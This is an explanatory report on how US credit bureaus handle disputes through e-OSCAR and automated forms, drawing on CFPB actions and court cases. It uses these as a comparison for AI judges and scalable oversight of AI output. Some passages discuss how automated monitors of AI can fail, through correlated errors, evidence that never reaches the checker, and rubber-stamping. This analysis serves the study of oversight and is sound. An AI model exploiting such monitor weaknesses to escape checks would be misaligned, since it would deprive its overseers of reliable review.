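# Automated Oversight and the Record of Credit Report Disputes

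## What is automated oversight, and why study credit disputes?

Automated oversight is the use of software to check work or decisions that are too numerous or too difficult for people to check one by one. The software may approve an item, reject it or pass it to a person. AI developers now use it to check the output of AI models, and some companies have begun to use it on complaints from the public. A much older example is the largely automated system that handles disputes over US credit reports, the files that lenders, landlords and employers consult about applicants. That system has run at very large scale for decades, and regulators, judges and journalists have all examined it.

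### A settled debt

Carmen Dixon-Rollins moved out of a rented apartment in June 2004 without paying the last month's rent, and her landlord sued. They settled that October for $530, which she paid by money order. The landlord did not tell its management company or the collection agency pursuing the debt about the settlement, so TransUnion, one of the three largest US credit bureaus, kept listing an unpaid collection account of $690.

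Between May 2007 and July 2008, Dixon-Rollins disputed the entry in writing four times. The federal trial judge Savage (2010) recounted in *Dixon-Rollins v. Experian Info. Solutions, Inc* that each time, TransUnion sent the collection agency a short electronic form (the ACDV), and the agency ticked a box to verify that the debt was outstanding. TransUnion relied on the tick alone and kept the entry until May 2009. Dixon-Rollins had supplied a letter from her attorney, a receipt for the money order and the names of people who knew about the settlement. TransUnion forwarded none of this, and one of its team leaders testified that it never forwarded consumers' material. A mortgage lender's former branch owner testified that the entry had raised Dixon-Rollins's mortgage rate from 5 to 5.5 percent, at a cost of about $15,000 over the loan. A jury found that TransUnion had broken the law willfully,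 and Savage let that finding stand.

TransUnion argued that a more thorough inquiry would have changed nothing, because Dixon-Rollins had sent her attorney's letter directly to the management company in December 2007 and the company had still insisted, based on its own records, that she owed $690. Savage thought a jury could reasonably reject this argument, but it does expose an ambiguity in the word "verified". The entry matched the creditor's records but was false, so checking it against those records again would not have revealed the error.

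ProPublica (2026) reported a recent case in which the bureaus used the same word. Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, had a $240,000 student loan on her credit report. She had documents showing that the loan was her ex-husband's and a letter from its account manager stating that she was not responsible for it. All three large bureaus answered that they had verified the debt as hers. She sued them, and ProPublica later reported that TransUnion had settled while Equifax and Experian had denied her claims in court. Her account therefore rests on documents and reporting, not on a trial as Dixon-Rollins's does.

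### Four roles

Both stories involve four roles, which recur in every system this report discusses. The record-maker produces the disputed item. Here that was the collection agency, which depended on what the landlord told it. The objector is the person who thinks the item is wrong. The checker, here TransUnion, has to decide whether the item stands. The supervisor is the authority that watches the checker and can make it do its job differently.

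In 2007 credit bureaus had almost no supervisor. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring cases against them but has no power to supervise them routinely. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which does have that power, only after the financial crisis of 2008. In Dixon-Rollins's case, a jury and a judge served as the supervisor instead, well over a year after her last dispute. The CFPB's oversight has since weakened. ProPublica reports that the agency has frozen investigations and dropped enforcement actions under the acting director who took over in February 2025.

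An organization can also fail to perform its role. TransUnion had a duty to check the disputed record, but it handed the question back to the agency that had made the record, and that agency ended up deciding the dispute.

### Bureaus, furnishers and the law

A credit bureau is a company that compiles credit histories and sells reports on them. Banks, card issuers, other lenders and debt collectors send it data about their customers, and are known as furnishers. The entry for a single account is called a tradeline, and it typically shows what someone borrowed, what they still owe and whether they paid on time. Consumers cannot opt out of this reporting, although it is voluntary for furnishers, who must follow certain rules if they report.

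By 2006, each of the three large bureaus already held records on as many as 1.5 billion accounts belonging to about 210 million people, according to the FTC and Federal Reserve Board's *Report to Congress on the Fair Credit Reporting Act Dispute Process* (2006), and more than 30,000 furnishers sent in some 4 billion updates a month. At that volume, even a tiny error rate produces many wrong entries, and the bureaus have no first-hand knowledge of the transactions behind them.

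The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) deals with this by giving consumers a right to dispute what a report contains. The word it uses for the inquiry that must follow is "reinvestigation". The CFPB's *First Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Redress, Disgorgement, and Civil Money Penalties* (2025), part of a lawsuit against Experian, sets out the duties of a bureau that receives a dispute. The accusations in that lawsuit are untested, but the duties come from the statute:

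- Within five business days, the bureau must notify the furnisher and pass on all relevant information that it received from the consumer.
- Within 30 days, unless an extension applies, it must complete a reasonable reinvestigation.
- It must then correct or delete anything that turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete, or that it cannot verify.
- Within five business days of finishing, it must give the consumer written notice of the result.

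Furnishers must also investigate the dispute, review what the bureau sends them and report back. If the entry is wrong, they must tell every nationwide bureau they supplied it to.

Under the third duty on the list, a bureau must delete an entry it cannot verify, even if nobody has disproved it. On paper, this means doubt favors the person disputing the entry, but in practice a great deal depends on what the bureau accepts as verification. If a ticked box is enough, verification is very easy to obtain.

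The low cost of automated checking matters because credit bureaus receive so many disputes. ProPublica reports that in 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million line items, or roughly 222,000 per worker. The company says it has added staff since. But no plausible amount of hiring would let people investigate each item without rushing, so some automation was probably unavoidable once consumers could dispute entries at this rate. What kind of checking the automation does is still an open question.

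### Why developers ask AI to check AI

AI developers face a similar shortage of human attention. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and a colleague of his who said that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read what the first had produced. These are individual remarks, but Bodkin and colleagues also measured activity in leading open-source AI projects and found that code output has risen while the number of human review comments per line has fallen.

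Scalable oversight is the research field that grew up around this problem. It covers methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check directly, often with help from other AI. Researchers differ on which of these two problems they emphasize. In 2016, Dario Amodei and others focused on making good use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and others focused on systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. *LLM Wardens* (2026) includes both volume and complexity in its definition. Bodkin and colleagues argue that volume is the more urgent problem, because there can be too much ordinary code for reviewers to check long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand.

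This distinction limits how far credit disputes can serve as a comparison. It takes no unusual ability to see that a $530 receipt bears on a $690 debt; the checker lacked the time to look into it, or the willingness. The difficulty in credit disputes is therefore almost entirely the amount of work rather than how hard it is. We can learn little from them about the central problem of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that describes scalable oversight as techniques by which less capable systems might oversee more capable ones.

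An AI judge is a model that grades, approves or rejects a model's output. Developers use AI judges during training, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that AI feedback based on written principles can partly replace continuous human judgment. Developers also use AI judges to check finished work. Anthropic's March 2026 announcement, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, reports that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200 percent in a year, review had become a bottleneck, and reviewers skimmed many proposed changes that needed a close reading. Anthropic now has a team of AI agents review nearly every proposed change. The agents search for bugs in parallel, try to confirm the ones they find and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from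 16 to 54 percent. At the time of the announcement, a human still decided whether to approve each change.

This is a fair argument for AI judges. The alternative to AI review was a tired engineer skimming the code, not an expert reading every line, so a reviewer that comments on three times as many changes may well be an improvement. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1 percent of the agents' findings as incorrect. That figure measures false alarms but not missed bugs, which are more dangerous in a system meant to catch errors.

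AI judges of this sort are in daily use. Researchers have also proposed more elaborate schemes, called scalable oversight, but Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using one in production.

### The same roles in AI systems

The four roles carry over to an AI judge and to an AI system that rules on complaints, though not equally well.

| Role | Credit dispute | AI that reviews AI output | AI that decides complaints |
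|---|---|---|---|
| Record-maker | Furnisher | Model that wrote the code or answer | Company or agency that made the original decision |
| Objector | Consumer | Often nobody; at times a user or engineer who notices a fault | Person who complains |
| Checker | Credit bureau | AI judge | AI system that rules on the complaint |
| Supervisor | CFPB, with the courts behind it | The developer's own staff, outside auditors, regulators | Managers, regulators, courts |

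The weakest match is the objector in the third column. A credit dispute begins with someone who has a reason to think the entry is wrong and who often holds evidence from outside the record, such as a receipt. An AI judge reviewing code has a harder job in this respect, because usually nobody has objected to anything. The judge has to find the fault unprompted, and it may have only the code and a description of the task to go on.

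Complaints come closer to the original, because a person with a grievance is present from the start. The main difference is that the organization that made the decision may also run the system that reviews it. AI can also be used before any ruling. Kumar and Mathur (2025), in *LLM Empowered Dispute management in Credit Reports*, describe a chatbot at TransUnion's UK business that answers consumers' questions before they file a dispute but does not decide disputes. It is meant to reduce the number of disputes by a projected 15 percent or so, partly by preventing those that would never succeed. Yet 43 percent of the disputes that UK consumers raised in 2024–25 did succeed. A fall in the number of disputes would not show whether the chatbot had cleared up misunderstandings or discouraged people who were right.

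### Rubber-stamping, and what the comparison can do

Rubber-stamping means approving items regardless of whether they are right. It is easily confused with approving nearly everything. Suppose that consumers dispute 100 entries, of which 40 are wrong. A checker that confirms 36 of the 40 wrong entries and 54 of the 60 correct ones may look discriminating because it rejected ten. But it confirmed 90 percent of each group, so its verdict doesn't help identify which entries are wrong. If only three of the 100 entries had been wrong, a checker that rejected those three and confirmed the other 97 would have done its job perfectly, despite its higher approval rate. Distinguishing a rubber stamp from a good check therefore requires knowing from an independent source which entries were wrong.

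Under this definition, rubber-stamping can happen in good faith and without a machine. An engineer who approves a change without reading it is rubber-stamping, and so is a clerk who ticks a box because the account on the form matches the account on the screen.

The Dixon-Rollins case suggests several ways AI judges might fail. A checker that consults the source of a record may tend to confirm the record. In the same way, an AI judge that resembles the model it grades may share its mistakes, a problem called correlated errors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents that monitor other agents are exposed to the same risks as those agents. Evidence may also get lost on the way to the checker, as the money order receipt did. An AI judge that sees only a summary of an agent's work could be in much the same position as the collection agency, which saw only a form. A supervisor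 may also find it far easier to measure how quickly checks finish than to count how many were wrong.

These are hypotheses, and credit files cannot confirm them for language models. There are reasons to expect some of them to fail. An AI judge can read every attached document at little cost, which a worker who handles hundreds of thousands of items a year cannot do. The judge's developer can run it again on the same case, or plant known errors and count how many it catches. A debt collector stands to gain when a debt stays on someone's file, while a model that grades another model's code has no comparable stake.

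## What happens to a credit dispute after a consumer files it?

Suppose a credit card company agrees to accept $600 to settle a $1,000 debt. The consumer pays, but the credit report still shows $400 overdue, so the consumer disputes the entry with the credit bureau. Regulators, lawyers and the industry have described the steps that follow. The bureau reduces the complaint to a code and sends a form to the furnisher, which here is the card company. The furnisher checks the form against its own records and answers with another code. The bureau then updates the file and writes to the consumer. The bureau and the furnisher exchange these codes through e-OSCAR (Online Solution for Complete and Accurate Reporting), a web platform that the bureaus own.

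### From paper forms to e-OSCAR

Before disputes were handled electronically, a bureau employee filled in a paper Consumer Dispute Verification form and mailed or faxed it to the furnisher, who marked an answer on it and sent it back. The bureaus' trade association, now called the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), began running an electronic network in 1993, according to the CFPB's *Key Dimensions and Processes in the U.S. Credit Reporting System* (2012). A web version followed in 2001. Equifax, Experian, TransUnion and a smaller bureau, Innovis, built the system, and Online Data Exchange has operated it since 2006. An electronic form, the Automated Credit Dispute Verification (ACDV), replaced the paper one.

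The FTC and Federal Reserve Board told Congress in 2006 that e-OSCAR had nearly 15,400 registered users by December 2004 and handled more than 83 percent of disputes. All three large bureaus had announced that they would stop accepting paper, which would make the electronic route compulsory. Several furnishers replied that they would refuse to pay e-OSCAR's fee. They argued that the bureaus would then have to delete any disputed entry those furnishers had supplied, because the furnishers would have no way to respond.

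The electronic system was faster. At one bureau in July 2004, furnishers using e-OSCAR had answered 51 percent of disputes by the tenth day, compared with 24 percent for furnishers using paper. By day 28, the figures were 94 and 82 percent. Furnishers that still used paper may have been smaller or already slower, so the system may not account for the whole gap. Even the consumer groups that criticized the dispute process told the two agencies that its speed was generally not a problem.

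The agencies called the evidence on the quality of investigations inconclusive. They recommended no new legislation, largely because Congress had amended the law in 2003 and the changes were still taking effect.

A higher response rate also means that fewer entries, both accurate and inaccurate, are deleted by default. When a furnisher doesn't answer in time, the bureau must delete the disputed entry. In 2002, about 16 percent of disputes ended this way. Some of the deleted entries were presumably accurate, so lenders lost true information. Others were presumably wrong, but were deleted only because the furnisher hadn't responded. By 2011, the share of disputes ending in default had fallen to 4 percent.

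In 2011, about 8 million contacts from consumers produced between 32 and 38 million disputed items at the three large bureaus, down from between 47 and 53 million in 2007, when more people were applying for mortgages. More recently, Equifax has processed about 765,000 disputes a month, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement whose findings Equifax neither admitted nor denied. In its lawsuit against Experian, the CFPB puts that company's volume at over a million a month. These numbers do not form a trend, because some count contacts, some items and some disputes.

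### A complaint becomes a code

In 2011, consumers filed 44 percent of their disputes by mail, 42 percent online and 13 percent by phone. However a dispute arrives, the bureau has to describe it with one or two codes from a standard list. The CFPB counted 29 codes in 2012, including "Not his/hers", "Claims account closed" and "Disputes current balance". Used singly or in pairs, they give 435 possible descriptions for tens of millions of disputed items.

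Wu (2009) wrote in *Automated Injustice*, a report for the National Consumer Law Center, that the bureaus had cut the list from 100 codes under their earlier system to 26 under e-OSCAR. CDIA gave the 26 codes to the FTC and the Federal Reserve for their 2006 report but declined to let them publish the list. CDIA feared that credit repair companies, which consumers pay to get negative entries removed, would use the codes to dispute accurate information.

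Five of the 26 codes accounted for 84.3 percent of disputes:

| What the code tells the furnisher | Share of disputes |
|---|---|
| The account belongs to somebody else | 30.5% |
| The account's status or history is wrong | 21.2% |
| Something is inaccurate, but the consumer gave no details | 16.8% |
| An amount is wrong | 8.8% |
| The consumer had closed the account | 7.0% |

Wu took these figures from congressional testimony by Leonard Bennett, a lawyer who represents consumers. They do not prove that the bureaus chose the wrong codes, since many people may have the same few problems. Claims that an account belonged to somebody else, through error or identity theft, still made up a third of e-OSCAR disputes in late 2011. The third code in the table is more suspicious, because it means the consumer gave no specific reason. Some lenders told the FTC and Federal Reserve Board that 30 to 40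 percent of their disputes arrived with catch-all codes like this, which made investigations slow and costly. Some consumers send vague disputes, but the CFPB alleges that Experian also uses the "no specific dispute" code for people who explained exactly what was wrong.

When a dispute comes by letter, a clerk picks the code. Wu quotes depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) from lawsuits of 2005 to 2007. A former TransUnion employee agreed that her role in a dispute ended once she had entered the code and sent it off. An Equifax vice president testified that contract workers in the Philippines did not telephone or email anyone about the disputes they processed. An Experian employee, asked about a letter with nearly 60 pages of supporting documents, said she would choose an option from a list. These clerks had the consumer's own account in front of them and could have noticed when no code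 fitted it, but they could do little about it beyond adding a short comment.

According to Wu, software often handled online disputes with no human involvement, matching the box the consumer ticked to one of the codes and sending that code to the furnisher.

### How a settlement turns into something else

If the CFPB's allegations against Experian are right, the consumer who settled for $600 would find no option for a settled account on the company's website. The site tells consumers to choose "Account paid in full" whether they paid the whole debt or settled it. Experian then translates that choice into code 106, which means that the consumer disputes the account's present or previous status or history. Code 010, "Settlement or partial payments accepted", would fit much better. Experian's agents use it for disputes that arrive by phone or mail, but the company does not allow it for disputes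 filed online.

The dispute loses information twice. The menu combines two different claims, that the consumer paid everything and that the creditor agreed to take less. Code 106 then omits the payment and leaves only a general disagreement about the account's status. An employee of the card company who receives this code may well look up the status, see $400 overdue and confirm the entry, which would be a reasonable answer to the question on the form. With code 010, the employee would at least have known to look for a settlement.

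The consumer knows what happened but chooses from the menu before Experian translates the dispute into a code. Experian could detect the problem more easily, without rereading any letters, by comparing the codes from mailed and website disputes. If code 010 appears regularly in mailed disputes but never in website disputes, some settlements disputed through the website must be going unrecorded.

The allegations remain unproven. The CFPB filed a second amended complaint in August 2025, the court refused to dismiss it in October, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in early 2026. Even the right code would not be enough to confirm every settlement. The collection agency had no record of Carmen Dixon-Rollins's settlement, for example.

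Equifax, like Experian, gives consumers a short list of dispute descriptions. The CFPB found that the descriptions on Equifax's website corresponded to less than a quarter of its internal codes. Equifax's procedures also encouraged its agents to use a small set of common, generic codes for disputes received by letter or phone.

Some coding mistakes would be easy for a computer to catch. For example, Experian's agents allegedly use "Claims account closed" for accounts that the report already shows as closed. A consumer is unlikely to request a change that has already been made, so a simple rule could flag the code for review.

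### What reaches the furnisher

In 2011, the bureaus passed an average of 85 percent of tradeline disputes to furnishers and handled the other 15 percent internally. Sometimes a bureau accepts the consumer's documents as proof and corrects the entry itself, which Experian calls an "internal update". But the 15 percent also includes disputes that the bureaus rejected as frivolous, such as repeats with no new information. The CFPB did not know how many ended in the consumer's favor.

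For the rest, the furnisher receives the ACDV, a one-page form that lists the consumer's name, address, Social Security number and date of birth, the tradeline as it currently appears, and the dispute code or codes. The form can also hold an explanation of up to 255 characters, such as "settled for $600, nothing left to pay", but in 2011 the bureaus included such text on only 26 percent of forms. The CFPB found that Equifax's explanations are sometimes cryptic or garbled, and that the company's website offers so little guidance that consumers rarely write one.

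Wu recounts the case of Rosemary Krajewski, which shows how much of a consumer's explanation can be lost before it reaches the lender. Krajewski had co-signed a loan for her ex-husband's car. Police towed the car after arresting her son in it, and the lender then repossessed it and reported the repossession to the bureaus. She told TransUnion that she had never missed a payment and that the repossession was improper. On its form, TransUnion told the lender only that she "claims company will change" the entry and asked it to verify all the account information. The lender compared the form with its computer records and verified everything. A second dispute ended the same way.

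For years, furnishers could not see the consumer's documents on e-OSCAR either. In 2006, CDIA called the viability of sending them "questionable." In 2012 the system still could not carry attachments, and industry representatives cited technical limits, privacy and the difficulty of telling whether documents were authentic. Wu did not believe the technical objection, because Equifax and TransUnion were already sending scanned disputes to contractors in the Philippines and India. The FTC and Federal Reserve Board thought that codes might be enough for most disputes but that missing documents could lead to wrong answers in some, and they had no good evidence of how many.

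e-OSCAR can now carry documents, and Experian's policy tells its agents to attach any that contain relevant information. This is a real improvement on the system that failed Dixon-Rollins. The CFPB alleges, however, that the agents sometimes leave documents out. The furnisher may have no way to notice, because a form that has lost its attachment can look just like one that never had any.

### The furnisher checks its own records

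An employee of the furnisher usually looks up the account on a computer and picks the response that matches the record. Some furnishers have more records to consult. Wells Fargo told the FTC and Federal Reserve Board that its staff might compare a dispute with payment histories, collection notes and loan documents. A lender can also call its customer.

But relevant records don't help if nobody checks them. Danny and Gay Robertson paid off a $222.22 store card balance by phone in October 2004, and GE Money Bank gave them a confirmation number. The bank's internal records showed the payment, but it failed to post it to their account and eventually passed the debt to a collector. When the Robertsons disputed the entry a year later, the bank verified the debt to TransUnion the same day it received the dispute form, and it answered Equifax in one day. Both replies would score very well on response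 time, but according to Wu, the bank had checked only the couple's identity.

Comparing records can also miss an error when the furnisher's records are accurate. Bureaus sort incoming data into files by name, address, Social Security number and similar details, and they sometimes put one person's loan in another person's file. The lender's record of the loan is then correct, but the loan belongs to somebody else. The CFPB warned in 2012 that furnishers were very likely to confirm such entries. The ACDV contains the disputing consumer's identifying details, so the furnisher can spot the mix-up if somebody notices that they differ from the borrower's. The differences can be easy to miss, because the people whose files get mixed tend to have similar details.

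### Two digits come back

The furnisher answers with a two-digit response code, which indicates whether the entry is accurate or needs to be changed or deleted, and supplies any changed data. In the Equifax case, the CFPB found that the furnisher has no way to explain how it investigated. The Mortgage Bankers Association had asked for a comment field as early as the 2006 report to Congress. Without one, an employee who read the whole loan file can send back the same code as one who glanced at a screen.

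e-OSCAR does check the answers for consistency. If an employee selects a code for an unchanged account but leaves data in the response fields, for example, the software displays an error message. Checks like this catch contradictions within a reply. They cannot show whether the consumer paid the debt.

The codes also make it hard to count how often consumers were right, because a furnisher that deletes disputed information is not necessarily admitting an error. In December 2023, e-OSCAR added two codes at furnishers' request. One of them, code 13, means that the information was accurate when the furnisher last reported it but that the furnisher has deleted it under its own policy.

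Changes are even harder to interpret. The CFPB published these industry figures on the outcomes of disputes in its 2012 study:

| Outcome | 2002 | 2004 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed on the furnisher's instructions | 27% | 54% | 61% |
| Verified as reported | 46% | 22% | 22% |
| Deleted at the furnisher's request | 10.5% | 18% | 13% |
| Deleted because the furnisher did not answer | 16% | 6% | 4% |
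| Deleted because of fraud | – | – | 0.5% |

The changes recorded in more than three-quarters of disputes in 2011 were not all wins for consumers. Many large furnishers automatically send the latest account data whenever they receive a dispute, and the table counts this as a change even if the furnisher rejects the consumer's claim. A change can also leave the consumer worse off. June Betts disputed a towing debt that a court had ruled she did not owe. In response to her second dispute, the debt collector raised the amount from $488 to $829, and Equifax put the higher figure in her report.

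### The update and the letter

At Equifax, software then keeps, changes or removes the entry according to the furnisher's answer, with little or no human review. Regulators have criticized this deference to furnishers at length. When a furnisher changes or deletes an account, the system also sends copies of the answer to the other bureaus the furnisher reports to, according to e-OSCAR's description of the service. This helps consumers because a successful dispute at one bureau can correct the record at all of them, but a mistaken change will spread just as easily.

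As the last step, the bureau sends the consumer a results letter. A clear letter is an important safeguard because the consumer knows more about the disputed debt than anyone else in the process and has the strongest reason to catch a mistake. The CFPB found that some of Equifax's letters stated both that the company had verified the information and that it had deleted the item. Equifax did not show the entry before and after the dispute, so people had to work out what had changed. Between February 2022 and May 2023, it also told about 250,000 people that their reinvestigations were still in progress when they were already over.

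Experian shows "before" and "after" versions, but the CFPB alleges that in some letters marked as updates, the two are identical. Others read that an item "was either updated or deleted" without saying which. The consumer with the settled debt might get a letter marked "Updated" with a balance that is still $400. That could mean that the card company rejected the settlement, or that nobody there knew about it. If the letter included the code Experian had sent, the consumer could see the problem immediately.

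### Answers from the furnisher's own software

A furnisher no longer has to use the e-OSCAR website to answer disputes. e-OSCAR's *Data Furnisher API Implementation Guide* explains how furnishers can connect their own software instead. The software searches for disputes, downloads each form with any attached images, and submits up to 50 answers at a time. e-OSCAR checks that the answers contain valid values and that each response code fits the accompanying data. A furnisher has to show that the connection works before going live, and is responsible for testing its own internal systems.

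The software must open each dispute before answering it. When it does, e-OSCAR sets a marker indicating that the furnisher has accessed the images. An auditor should be careful with that marker, because it would be identical if a program downloaded a receipt and no person or machine ever examined it.

The website has also become more automated. Since August 2023, furnishers have been able to link related cases and answer one of them as the "Leader", according to e-OSCAR's updates. The system then copies everything except the response code into the "Follower" cases. This saves a lot of typing, but an error in the copied information will reach the other cases unless an employee spots it. In December 2025, e-OSCAR introduced optional emails that remind furnishers of answers due in five days (e-OSCAR, 2025). The emails contain no case details, so they help furnishers meet deadlines but don't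 improve the quality of the investigation.

The connection guide doesn't mention AI and lets the furnisher choose its own internal software. A clerk, a fixed set of rules or a language model could produce the answer, and the bureau would receive the same two digits. A language model might well handle a settlement letter better than a hurried clerk, but it would need the letter. If the bureau sent only code 106, even a very capable model would have no reason to think the dispute was about a settlement, unless it found a settlement in the card company's own records.

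## What did regulators find inside the bureaus' dispute systems?

In January 2025, the CFPB brought cases against two of the three large bureaus over how they handle disputes. It sued Experian on January 7 and settled with Equifax ten days later. Equifax agreed to pay a $15 million penalty but neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings. Experian is fighting the lawsuit, so the claims against it are still unproven. A settlement is stronger evidence than a contested complaint, although companies also settle to avoid the cost of a trial.

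Both cases are much more about procedures than results. The CFPB found, for example, that Equifax accepted furnishers' answers without review in "the vast majority" of disputes, but it did not estimate how many of those answers were wrong.

### How Equifax treated furnishers' answers

Equifax sends disputes to furnishers, settles a small number itself, and sends disputes about bankruptcies to an outside company that searches public records. The CFPB found systemic failures in all three processes.

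The CFPB described Equifax's exchange with furnishers as "almost entirely automated". An employee's review adds little when a lender agrees that an entry is wrong and asks Equifax to delete it, but automation is a problem when Equifax already has evidence against the furnisher's answer. According to the CFPB, Equifax did not compare the answer with the consumer's documents even when the two conflicted. Its software screened answers for illogical data, but the rules missed some of it, and no employee reviewed what got through.

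Equifax also had no process for taking a furnisher's track record into account. Suppose that in one month a debt collector confirmed 50 debts that consumers' court papers showed they did not owe. Equifax would accept the collector's answer to the next dispute as readily as a careful bank's. Unlike a single consumer, a bureau that handles hundreds of thousands of disputes a month can see such a pattern.

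### Documents that nobody read or accepted

Equifax accepted only a narrow set of documents as proof. Even these generally had to show the consumer's name, address and full account number, and some also needed the furnisher's letterhead. The CFPB found that Equifax rejected many otherwise reliable documents because they lacked one of these. Equifax could reject a genuine letter confirming a settlement because the creditor had printed only the last four digits of the account number.

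The rule may have stopped more honest people than forgers, though the CFPB did not measure this. An honest consumer cannot add account digits that the creditor left out, but a forger can copy a letterhead and type the full number. Bureaus still have reason to worry about forged documents.

Equifax did not publish its criteria for accepting documents or tell consumers when or why it had rejected one, and it sometimes rejected documents that met the criteria. Its agents did not review most of the documents that consumers submitted online, which violated the company's own policy. Consumers would have had no way to tell whether Equifax had rejected a document or never reviewed it.

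Some of these documents may still have helped, because Equifax normally attaches them to the ACDV for the furnisher to read. The consumer then depends on the furnisher to take evidence against its own records seriously.

A bureau must block fraudulent entries within four business days of receiving an identity theft report and the other required proof. Between 2017 and 2019, Equifax failed to review the police reports and FTC affidavits that identity theft victims submitted with online disputes. It has since started reviewing them, but the CFPB found that it rejects some under restrictive requirements it does not disclose.

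### The third dispute in 90 days

A consumer who thinks the bureau made a mistake can dispute the entry again. But if a consumer disputed the same item more than twice within 90 days, Equifax presumed that the further disputes were "frivolous or irrelevant" unless they included new information.

There is a reasonable case for a rule like this. Repeat disputes cost money to process, and a credit repair company can send the same letter many times in the hope that a furnisher will eventually miss a deadline. But the rule causes trouble when combined with the way Equifax treated documents. A consumer might upload a receipt on March 1. Nobody reads it, and a letter arrives at the end of the month confirming the debt. She sends the receipt again in April, with the same result. When she tries a third time in May, she is still within 90 days of her first attempt, and the receipt no longer counts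 as new information. She needs a different document, but she doesn't know anything was wrong with the first one.

A repeat dispute is weak evidence both that the consumer is persistent and possibly mistaken and that the earlier check failed. According to the CFPB, Equifax had no adequate procedure for telling these cases apart, and it did not tell the furnisher when the consumer had already won a dispute about the same information. Equifax had recognized internally that it could not identify these consumers, but it did not devote the resources to fix the problem.

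Unclear results letters make it harder for consumers to get errors fixed. Equifax sent about 250,000 letters that mistakenly said a dispute was still in progress. Anyone who believed one had a good reason to wait instead of disputing the entry again or finding a lawyer.

The CFPB alleges that Experian's letters give the word "Updated" four definitions, some of which cover changes to information the consumer never disputed. A consumer who disputes a balance may therefore learn that something in the entry changed, but not whether the balance did. Other letters allegedly show how the account looked before the dispute but not after.

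### Bankruptcies and a cheap source of truth

It can be expensive to find out whether a landlord agreed over the phone to accept a smaller payment. It is much easier to find out how a bankruptcy case ended, because the outcome is in US federal court records, which anyone can search online through PACER for a small fee.

Equifax's policies nonetheless did not provide for agents to check PACER, even when a consumer's documents contradicted the outside company's findings. Until February 2023, Equifax generally did not send that company the consumer's documents either. The company ran an automated search, and Equifax relied on the result without meaningfully auditing or testing the data. The CFPB found many cases in which Equifax wrongly deleted or kept a bankruptcy.

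In 2020, Equifax discovered that its results letters had described about 50,000 consumers' bankruptcies as "discharged" instead of "dismissed". A discharge releases a person from debts, whereas a dismissal ends the case, usually without that relief. Neither this mistake nor the wrongful deletions consistently favored creditors, so they look more like the result of nobody testing the system than of bias toward creditors.

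Equifax could easily have found the correct answer, but its process did not include a step for looking it up. Shortages of staff and time explain much about credit disputes, but they do not explain this failure well.

### What the CFPB alleges about Experian

In its lawsuit, the CFPB alleges that Experian similarly defers to furnishers, regularly relying on their answers alone even when it has reason to doubt them. Sometimes the reason is a document from the consumer, such as a settlement agreement or proof that the furnisher had already agreed to delete the entry. Sometimes it is in Experian's own files, which may confirm a bankruptcy or a settlement payment. Experian allegedly does not ask the furnisher questions about the conflict, such as whether a settlement agreement exists or whether a letter is genuine.

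In other disputes, the furnisher's answer is impossible on its face. The complaint gives two examples:

- The overdue part of a debt is larger than the whole debt.
- A consumer first falls behind on a loan a month after paying it down to zero.

A checker can tell from these answers alone that something is wrong in the furnisher's records. Experian allegedly accepts some of them as they are and changes others using preset business rules to make the data look consistent, without checking the change with the furnisher or another reliable source.

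Suppose a lender answers that a consumer owes $400 in total but has $900 overdue. A rule might lower the overdue amount to $400. The entry now makes sense, but nobody has checked whether the consumer owes $400, $900 or nothing. The change also removes the clearest sign of a problem, so a future lender, or an auditor who inspected only the finished file, would see an ordinary overdue debt.

Experian allegedly refuses, in most circumstances, to investigate disputes about "hard inquiries". A hard inquiry is the entry that appears in a person's credit report when they apply for credit and the lender asks to see their file, and it often affects their credit score. A consumer who never applied may dispute the inquiry. Unless the consumer alleges fraud or identity theft, or meets similarly narrow criteria, Experian sends a notice explaining what inquiries are and leaves the entry in place.

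The largest number in the complaint is the more than 2 million disputes that Experian allegedly failed to forward to furnishers within the legal limit of five business days between January 2018 and October 2021. If the company was receiving about a million disputes a month throughout, roughly 4 percent of them went out late. The CFPB could count late disputes because computers record when each dispute arrives and leaves. The complaint gives no comparable count of false entries that Experian confirmed.

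Experian also allegedly missed the 30-day limit for finishing an investigation. Between February 2019 and February 2020, it deleted more than 100,000 disputed tradelines instead of investigating them in time. It later processed the disputes and put some of the tradelines back.

### How a deleted debt comes back

The FCRA sets conditions for reinsertion, the return of a deleted entry. The furnisher must certify that the information is complete and accurate. The bureau must notify the consumer within five business days, identify the furnisher and explain that the consumer can add a statement to the file. It must also have reasonable procedures to stop deleted information from reappearing.

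Equifax usually hides a deleted entry instead of erasing it, so that its system can recognize the entry if a furnisher sends it again. The CFPB found two weaknesses in this practice. In some circumstances, Equifax erased the entry completely and had nothing to compare a new entry against. When it did keep a record, it blocked a new entry only if certain fields matched the hidden one exactly or with trivial differences.

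Debt collectors often sell debts to one another, and a sale changes several of those fields. When a bureau deletes a debt from a credit report, it does not cancel the debt or remove it from the collector's books. The collector can therefore sell the account to another company, which may know nothing about the dispute and report the debt as its own. This invented example shows what the bureau might see:

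| Field | Deleted entry | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| Company reporting the debt | First collector | Second collector |
| Account number | 4471 | 90218 |
| Current balance | $1,900 | $2,050 |
| Original creditor | A dental clinic | The same clinic |
| Date of first missed payment | March 2022 | March 2022 |

A rule that checks for the same collector and account number would treat this as a new debt. A person would probably suspect it was the old one, because the clinic and the date are the same. The CFPB alleges that Experian's procedures block a deleted tradeline only when the same furnisher reports it again, and that Experian never compares the original creditor, the date of first delinquency or the balances to catch a debt that has been sold.

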